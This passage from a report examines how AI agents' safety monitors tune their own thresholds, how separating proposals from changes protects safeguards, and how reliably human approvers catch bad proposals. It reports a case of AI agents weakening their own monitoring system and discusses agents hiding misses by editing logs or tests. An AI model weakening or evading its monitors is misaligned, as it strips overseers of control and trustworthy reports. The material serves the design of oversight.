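The software checks who sent the proposal, whether it is current and which way it moves the setting. It does not check whether 1.30 is a better value than 1.20, so the risk officer has to judge that. To protect privacy, KYA shares only counts and new weights between organisations, so the officer can't examine the incident behind the proposal. The officer could at least rescore the bank's own agents at both settings and see which would move into a higher band.

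KYA can also derive proposals from a customer's own incidents. It identifies the risk factors that applied to the agent involved and suggests higher weights for them. Its documentation says "Never auto-tune" these weights, because one false alarm could silently weaken the safeguards. But if KYA accepts only changes that tighten the safeguards, the more likely result is safeguards so strict that people work around them.

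The direction check also depends on whether KYA compares the new value with the default or with the current value, and Quadri describes it both ways. Suppose the default weight for personal data is 12, a bank has raised it to 30, and someone proposes 20. If KYA compares 20 with the default, the proposal passes even though it loosens the bank's current setting. If KYA compares 20 with the current value, the proposal fails, and the bank may be unable to correct a weight it set too high. Anyone who adopts the software should find out which comparison it makes and put a separate gate on the defaults, since the rule does not stop platform administrators from lowering them.

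Quadri tested each of the four checks 100 times in each of three runs, using inputs designed to fail that check. KYA rejected the input in all 1,200 tests. Quadri acknowledges that this confirms only that the checks work as written, and does not show that they would withstand an attacker. The risk weights come mainly from expert judgment, and Quadri has not yet calibrated them against data from real use.

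### What the Release Gates tests found

Antahkarana scores how new or risky an action looks and notifies a person if the score passes a threshold. In a demonstration, the system used evidence from near misses to propose lowering that threshold from 0.80 to 0.59, so that it would notify people about more actions. The proposal passed its tests and took effect without human approval.

Two features make an agent's proposals to change its own safeguards easier to trust. The system determines whether a change tightens or loosens the policy, regardless of what the proposer claims. Each proposal must also include a prediction of its effect on recorded cases, and the system closes the proposal if the measured effect differs from the prediction.

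The table shows Soni's results for the tests most relevant to threshold changes. Each "test case" is one automated check of the software, not one harmful event.

| What Soni tested | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether malicious instructions can cause a real action | 16 | Blocked 432 of 432 attacks |
| Whether feedback can improve thresholds without loosening them | 13 | Miss rates fell from 50%, 58% and 67% to zero on three sets of recorded data, with no false alarms before or after |
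| Whether an action can bypass authorisation, and whether the system can adopt its own proposal | 18 | No bypass in any of the 291 states of a simplified model, and one tightening adopted |

None of the 432 attacks succeeded, but the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.7%, even for attacks of the same kind.

With zero misses and zero false alarms, the threshold separated every harmful event in the data from every harmless one. Real data rarely separate so neatly, so the result is weak evidence of how many false alarms a tightening normally adds. Soni does not state how many harmful events the data contained. The original miss rates match 6, 7 and 8 misses out of 12, which may mean that the sets were small. Zero misses in only 12 harmful events would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 22%.

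For the bypass test, Soni also ran the checking software on deliberately broken versions of the design to make sure it could detect a fault. This was sensible, because a checker that never reports a problem may itself be faulty. But the simplified model leaves out the component that computes risk scores, so the test can't show whether harmful actions score above 0.59.

Soni measured all of these results and calls them "self-graded". The paper outlines a challenge for outside attackers and a field trial with pass marks set in advance, but neither was complete when the paper was published.

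### How a hospital would set a value

*ClinGuard* describes in more detail how people should choose a threshold. One setting, initially 0.9, is the minimum confidence the software must have in its reading of an unclear clinical note. Below this minimum, the system asks for a revision or passes the case to a person.

A hospital first runs the checks without carrying out any of the agent's actions. It collects at least a few hundred transactions. Clinicians who did not write the rules then judge a sample that includes extra cases near the cutoff. The person responsible for that area sets the cutoff and records the reason. The hospital also records the permitted range, the number of cases judged, the approver's name and the date.

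A few hundred transactions may be too few to measure the miss rate precisely. If 30 out of 300 should have gone to a person and the software missed three, the estimated miss rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence range is about 3% to 26%. As in banks, sampling near the cutoff provides little information about cases further away.

When someone changes one of the rules, the hospital runs the old and new versions on stored transactions. Any transaction that only the new version blocks needs a review, and any that only the new version allows needs approval from a named person. Sorting a change by its effects helps when it tightens some cases and loosens others, because a check based only on whether a number went up or down could miss the loosening.

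The evidence for the framework comes from bench tests that introduced five kinds of deliberate fault, such as a missing document or an invented policy number. The checks caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic patient records and 87.4% of 500 in records from a hospital research database. But none of the transactions reached approval, partly because the records lacked required forms, so the tests can't measure how often the framework would let legitimate work through. A planned trial at Duke Health would begin to measure this.

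### When tightening does harm

Tightening an alert threshold can overwhelm the people who review alerts. Suppose 100 of an agent's actions each day score above 0.80 and another 500 score between 0.59 and 0.80. If each takes two minutes to check, lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.59 increases the work from about three hours a day to 20. Reviewers may then start approving actions without checking them, or ask for a threshold above 0.80.

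Soni's tests offer some protection, because a proposed policy has to do better than a fixed default on recorded cases without adding false alarms. But if those cases include too little ordinary work, a threshold could pass and still block many legitimate actions. Reversing it would count as loosening, so the threshold would stay in force until a person acted.

Strict rules can also encourage people to hide problems. Eide and Holt warn that operators who expect a suspension to be permanent have a reason to avoid detection. Their design therefore lets a suspended robot return in stages. It first plans actions that people confirm, then works under full supervision, and regains its authority only after an audit finds the cause and confirms the repair.

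Mistakes can build up too. Suppose a robot's authority depends on its worst ever reading, and the robot has one reading a day with a 0.1% chance of a false bad result. Over five years, or 1,825 readings, the chance of at least one false bad result is:

1 − 0.999¹⁸²⁵ = 0.84, or 84%

Without a way to reset the authority, most such robots would eventually lose some of it because of a measurement error. Eide and Holt would quarantine a bad reading until a second reading or other evidence confirmed it. If it took two false readings in a row to reduce a robot's authority, and the errors were independent, the five-year risk of losing authority by mistake would fall to about 0.2%. Confirming a real fault would also take a day longer, so they exempt immediate dangers, such as collisions.

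A system that tightens automatically but loosens only by hand can also accumulate restrictions, much as SigmaHQ's security rules accumulated exclusions.

The sources disagree about how bad excessive tightening can be. Quadri argues that an attacker who forged KYA recommendations could cause friction but not expose a customer to more risk. That is plausible for a bank, where a false restriction mostly delays loans. But Eide and Holt describe a robot moving a patient from a bed to a wheelchair. If a safeguard withdrew the robot's authority and it stopped at once, the patient could fall. In their design, except in emergencies, the robot instead slows down, brings the patient to a supported position and asks a qualified person to take over.

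Automatic tightening is reasonable only when the work it stops can wait. Even then, people should approve limits in advance, such as the strictest permitted threshold and the largest number of extra alerts per day. They should also review each tightening after a set time, and can restore the approved baseline if the tightening was unnecessary.

### A safeguard that retrains itself

One system already in use relies much less on human approval. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail at the security company Sangfor. It is a small AI model that screens conversations with larger models and labels each conversation as harmful or harmless. When people find new ways around the guardrail, other AI agents generate training examples, check them, retrain the guardrail and return it to service.

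People confirm that a new threat is real and take over if the agents can't deal with it, but they do not approve each new version. This resembles a plan authorised in advance for medical AI, except that Sangfor sets its own tests. The system takes 16 to 24 hours to adapt to a new threat, including about two hours of human work, whereas the manual process took 40 to 90 hours. Over two months, it handled 14 of 15 new threats without a person taking over.

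Speed is a strong argument for this arrangement, because new attacks can appear within days and each day of delay leaves the guardrail vulnerable to them. But the human check happens before the agents produce a solution, so it can't catch a faulty one.

People also see only some of the potential threats. To find new kinds of harmful content, the software measures how different each conversation is from the guardrail's training data. It keeps those more unusual than 99% of the training examples and groups similar ones together. The blue team, Sangfor's security reviewers, sees a group only when it has at least 30 conversations, so this method would miss a new threat that appeared in only 20. Customers can still report such threats. The software recalculates the threshold for "unusual" after each update, so this threshold also changes with the data.

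Retraining also makes it hard to apply a rule that accepts only tightening. A new version of the guardrail may block more requests about gambling and fewer about something else, so no single number measures whether it has become stricter. Ming and colleagues try to keep the guardrail from blocking too much by training it on harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request for material that discourages gambling. Sangfor could also compare the old and new versions on stored conversations, as *ClinGuard* does with transactions, and require approval for conversations that the old version blocked but the new one would allow.

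### Testing a proposal on fresh data

An agent can produce proposals much faster than a person, so one is more likely to pass a test by luck. Suppose an agent writes 50 versions of a monitor's instructions, each with a true sensitivity of 88%, and tests them all on the same 100 harmful events. If their errors are independent, the best version will typically catch about 95 of those events, but it would probably catch only about 88% of new ones.

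*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) requires the agent to freeze a proposal before anyone draws the data for its final audit. The agent can use other data to develop the proposal, but it does not control the audit. If anyone uses the audit results to change the proposal, the revised version needs fresh data. A log records which cases each proposal used and whether the agent saw the results.

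To pass, a proposal must improve on the current version by a set amount on at least one chosen measure. It must also stay within a set margin of a fixed reference version on every protected measure. For a monitor, sensitivity could be a protected measure, so that small losses from successive changes could not add up to more than the margin. No improvement can make up for breaking certain requirements, such as limits on which tools the agent may use. A proposal that passes goes into limited use before the change becomes permanent.

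The audit may depend on software that grades the agent's work, and a proposed change can affect how the software grades as well as the work itself. For example, a change in writing style might raise an agent's grades without making its answers more accurate. Lonkar's method compares the software's grades with those from a more trusted procedure, such as human review, and repeats the comparison for each proposal.

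All this requires a lot of data. The method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a formula that limits how far an average is likely to be from its true value. To measure the difference between two versions, each scored from 0 to 1, it needs about this many cases:

*n* = 2 ln(1/*α*) / *t*²

Here *α* is the permitted chance of error and *t* is the margin. With a 5% chance of error, a margin of 5 points needs about 2,400 cases and a margin of 2 points needs about 15,000. Those figures cover one measure and one proposal, and checking the grading software takes more cases. A sensitivity test would have to use only harmful events, and few organisations have thousands of those. The rest would probably have to create artificial ones, accept a wider margin or use a less conservative formula. Lonkar tested the statistics in a simulation, not on a real agent.

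### Separating the proposal from the change

A careful audit gives little protection if the agent can change a safeguard without going through it. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its agents had weakened parts of an internal system for monitoring them after interpreting routine instructions as permission (*OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system*, The Straits Times).

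Telling an agent to get permission before changing a safeguard does not protect the safeguard if the agent also judges whether it has permission. The person or system that proposes a change should therefore not be able to apply it. A separate system should apply the change, and only after receiving the approval or test result that the organisation requires. This protects the safeguard whether the agent has misunderstood an instruction or is trying to avoid oversight, and the organisation doesn't have to work out which first.

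The designs differ in how far they separate an agent from control over its safeguards. In Antahkarana, a proposal can change only policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. It can't include changes to the tests used to judge it. In *ClinGuard*, the agent has no permission to carry out actions, and people maintain the rules. KYA stores proposals as pending until an operator approves them, but its core software runs in the same process as the agent, so a bank that uses it should make sure approval requires credentials the agent can't reach.

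The separation should also cover the monitor itself, its logs and the data people use to test it. An agent that switched off a log or edited the test cases could hide misses without changing a threshold, much as U.S. Bank did when it stopped sampling.

Separation does not require a person to approve every change. Antahkarana can tighten a threshold without human approval, but only after the change passes tests that the proposer can't alter. When a change would loosen a threshold, the same tests can give the person deciding some evidence.

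## How well people judge the proposals they approve

The main objection to approval gates is that people may approve changes by habit, without examining the evidence, in which case the gate adds delay but little protection. In controlled studies, reviewers often accept bad advice from software, though how often varies widely with the task and the person.

### Three causes of a bad approval

Automation bias can lead people to approve bad proposals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting contradictory information. People also approve bad ones when they have more proposals than they can examine, or when nothing they can see shows that a proposal is bad.

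Suppose a monitor proposes a looser threshold that would have silenced the alerts for three past incidents. An approver shows automation bias if they see those incidents on a chart and accept anyway because the software is usually right. An approver with 200 proposals to review may never open the chart. If the chart leaves the incidents out, even a careful approver will probably accept. Sending people fewer proposals would help with overload but would not fix a misleading chart.

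Automation bias can occur without overload. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 38 of 560 assessments with advice, or about 7%, they changed a correct judgment to a wrong one. The 560 include cases where the AI was right, so the rate for wrong advice alone must be higher. The overall rate was about the same with and without time pressure, although the errors were larger under pressure. The experts also corrected 29 mistakes after good advice.

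### Security analysts and an AI agent's verdicts

The study most like a threshold gate is a randomised trial at Microsoft, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). Professional security analysts sorted 25 emails that users had reported as possible phishing. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict on each email and a short explanation. Bono changed some verdicts so that each queue contained one harmful email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

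| Email and agent's verdict | Analysts' error rate without advice | Analysts' error rate with advice | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, correctly marked malicious | 18% | 12% | No |
| Harmless, correctly marked harmless | 35% | 14% | Yes |
| Harmless, wrongly marked malicious | 48% | 54% | No |
| Harmful, wrongly marked harmless | 17% | 46% | Yes |

Analysts who saw a wrong "harmless" verdict missed the harmful email nearly three times as often as those who worked alone. A wrong "malicious" verdict had no clear effect. The wrong "harmless" verdict resembles a bad proposal to loosen a threshold, because accepting either one means ignoring something dangerous.

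Each analyst saw only one email of each altered kind, so the 46% is about 26 people. The group with advice saw the wrongly cleared email among 19 harmless ones in the later part of the queue, while the other group saw its emails in random order. Fatigue or a run of harmless emails may explain some of the difference. Bono had told the analysts that about 95% of the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were correct, so some trust was reasonable.

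Analysts with a year or less of experience found 8 to 9 percentage points more of the harmful emails than more experienced analysts did, perhaps because junior analysts do more of this work every day.

Microsoft sells the agent, and Bono concludes that it should close the emails it considers harmless without human review, which would save a lot of time. But analysts who saw the wrong "harmless" verdict still caught the harmful email 54% of the time, and an organisation that dropped the review would miss those emails.

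### Doctors and programmers

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which experience made more difference. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 36 people who wrote short programs with an AI coding agent. In two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not detect. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions but fixed just 28 of 71 such defects (39%).

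| Result | Least experienced | Middle group | Most experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms rated correctly when the advice was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Mammograms rated correctly when the advice was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |
| Hidden coding defects fixed | 16.7% | 39.1% | 57.1% |

When the advice was wrong, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong answer more often than the right one. The coding groups were small, with six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Neither study gives results for people working without advice.

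In 65 of the 71 failures, the programmers did some checking beyond the required test, so laziness doesn't explain most of them. But in 23 cases the only extra checks were general ones, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's charges. A test with a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, but rerunning the example would not. Replaying a threshold change over a quiet period has the same weakness.

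Reviewers' confidence is also a poor guide to whether they caught a defect. Of the participants who missed one and rated their confidence, 79% gave it four or five out of five. Time spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes on tasks where participants caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

Training does not remove automation bias either. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training diagnosed six written cases with optional advice from a language model. Those offered correct advice scored 84.9%, while those offered wrong advice on three cases scored 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the wrong advice affected only those three cases, it lowered scores on them by about 28 points. About 70% of the doctors consulted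 the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

### Evidence that people resist bad advice

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviewed 13 relevant studies and found evidence of automation bias in nine and none in four. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. Many of the other participants were online workers with little reason to be careful.

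People can also be too sceptical. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US Military Academy with members of the public. The academy sample followed wrong advice in 9.0% of cases and the public sample in 3.9%, and both were significantly more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice. At a threshold gate, rejecting a good proposal lets false alarms continue or, if the proposal would have made the monitor more sensitive, lets misses continue.

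None of these studies tested threshold changes. The nurses in the Yale study rarely saw their monitor's prompt, so the study provides little evidence of how well they judged it. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on the oversight of AI consists mostly of conceptual work and controlled studies of artificial tasks. The error rates above are therefore a reason for caution, but not reliable estimates for a particular hospital or bank.

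### What an approval rate can and can't show

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave the figure as 93%.

A 97% approval rate can be consistent with careful review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of commands if only one in 100 were dangerous. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, although they may reject a safe plan because they want something else. Engineers at Company-X rejected about two-thirds of the proposed rule changes.

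In an Anthropic experiment with 1,053 paid testers, researchers replaced the text of one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests, which suggests that repetition made people less careful.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In an earlier test, the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had exceeded its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes sense only if they do so more carefully than the testers did.

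### Estimating what reviewers miss

Suppose two reviewers each receive 100 proposals, five of them harmful. Reviewer A rejects two of the harmful ones, so the other three take effect, while Reviewer B rejects all five.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful proposals rejected | 2 | 5 |
| Sound proposals rejected | 5 | 2 |
| Total approved | 93 | 93 |
| Harmful proposals that take effect | 3 | 0 |

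The approval log shows 93 approvals and seven rejections for both. It can't show that three of A's approvals were harmful, just as an alert log can't show the problems a monitor missed.

Planted test proposals can help estimate how many harmful proposals a reviewer approved. Suppose the organisation adds 20 proposals that it knows are bad, and reviewer A rejects eight of them, or 40%. If investigation confirms that A also rejected two real proposals that were harmful, there were probably about 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5 real harmful proposals in total, so about three took effect. This estimate is rough because, with only 20 tests, the 95% confidence range for A's rejection rate is about 22% to 61%. The number of harmful approvals could therefore be anywhere from one to seven, even before allowing for chance in the two real rejections.

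More tests would narrow the range but could change how people behave, because they raise the share of bad proposals. Twenty planted proposals raise it from 5% to 21%, and 100 would raise it to more than half. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) describes a field experiment in which 290 people looked for cancerous cells in images. About a third of the images were tests with known answers, and participants saw the correct answer after each one. When half of the test images were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells in the remaining images but raised more false alarms.

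An organisation that mainly wants to measure its reviewers should therefore plant tests sparingly and combine the results over many months. One that wants to keep reviewers alert could plant more tests and tell them the answers, but the benefit may fade quickly. In the coding study, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had failed visibly, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence.

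The planted proposals also need to resemble real ones, and someone outside the tuning team should write them. When a reviewer approves a planted proposal, the system must record the approval without applying the change, as Anthropic did by changing only the text that testers saw.

### What to show the approver

An approver reviewing a proposal to loosen a threshold should first see which past alerts would disappear, starting with those people confirmed as real. They also need incident reports or results from sampling below the threshold, which can reveal events the monitor already misses. The current value should appear next to the approved baseline so that small changes don't add up unnoticed, as exclusions in security rules did.

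No published trial appears to have tested this display for threshold changes, but the coding study offers some support for it. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that could reveal the hidden defect, and they recognised the problem in 30 of them. The participants who produced this evidence may already have been better programmers, so giving everyone the same evidence might help less.

More information does not always help people judge proposals better. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a display that listed a task's requirements and an AI agent's assumptions. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. A medical education review, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, reports that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. Reviewers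 should therefore see the list of lost alerts before the software's argument for the change.

A warning from an independent source looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors reviewed six cases with AI advice, half of it wrong. Some doctors also saw the AI's general accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on scores from three other AI models. Those doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). A threshold gate could use a separate program to test each proposal on past data and flag any that would have missed confirmed alerts. But a green light on a bad proposal might make people more likely to accept it.

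### Reasons, second reviewers and fewer decisions

These remedies also appear to be untested for threshold changes. Support for requiring a written reason comes from research on "cognitive forcing", which makes people think about a problem before or while they receive advice. Dissanayake and colleagues cite experiments in which it reduced overreliance on AI. The gate should require a reason for approving a looser threshold as well as for rejecting one, because a form that appears only after "Reject" would make approval easier. In an experiment with 2,784 people, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes, participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra effort.

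A second reviewer helps if the two people make different mistakes. If the second reviewer independently rejected 40% of the harmful proposals that Reviewer A accepted, the number taking effect would fall from 3 to 1.8. If both reviewers trusted the same misleading chart, the number would stay at 3.

Adding more people and taking a majority vote can increase the share of harmful cases missed. Epping and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which students missed 51.1% of cancerous cells when only 10% of the images showed one. The majority vote of seven students missed more than a typical individual did. When each person is more likely to be wrong than right about a harmful case, the majority is usually wrong more often in a larger group. A gate for rare but serious errors should therefore let either reviewer block a change, though this will also block more good changes.

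Part of the evidence for sending people fewer decisions is the drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who becomes less reliable after 25 reviews. When the reviewer saw all of an AI agent's actions, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when the reviewer saw only 64% of the actions. But Turan assumed how quickly the reviewer would tire, so the simulation shows that too much review could reduce safety, not that it does in practice.

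*SAFETY SENTRY* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) describes software that lets clearly safe actions proceed, refuses harmful ones and asks a person about the rest. Filtering out routine cases might help reviewers, because people are less likely to miss a harmful case when such cases are less rare. But reviewers will never see a harmful change that the filter wrongly passes.

Combining proposals into larger decisions is riskier. Participants in the coding study said they checked less when there was too much code to inspect efficiently. One request covering 20 identical servers may be easier to judge than 20 separate ones, but reviewers could miss a bad change in a bundle of 20 unrelated ones.

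### The EU's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able to override the system's output. The design must also help them stay aware of what the law calls automation bias, "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when the system gives people information or recommendations for their decisions (European Commission, *Article 14*).

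This duty, like the Act's other high-risk duties, does not apply until December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. It would apply to a self-tuning monitor only if the monitor were a high-risk system or part of one.

Article 14 requires two competent people to confirm each match from certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, with exceptions for some police and border work, but this rule does not cover threshold changes. The article also does not set a maximum error rate for reviewers or require planted tests. Awareness alone may help little, since the doctors in Pakistan had learned to evaluate AI output critically and still did worse when the advice was wrong.
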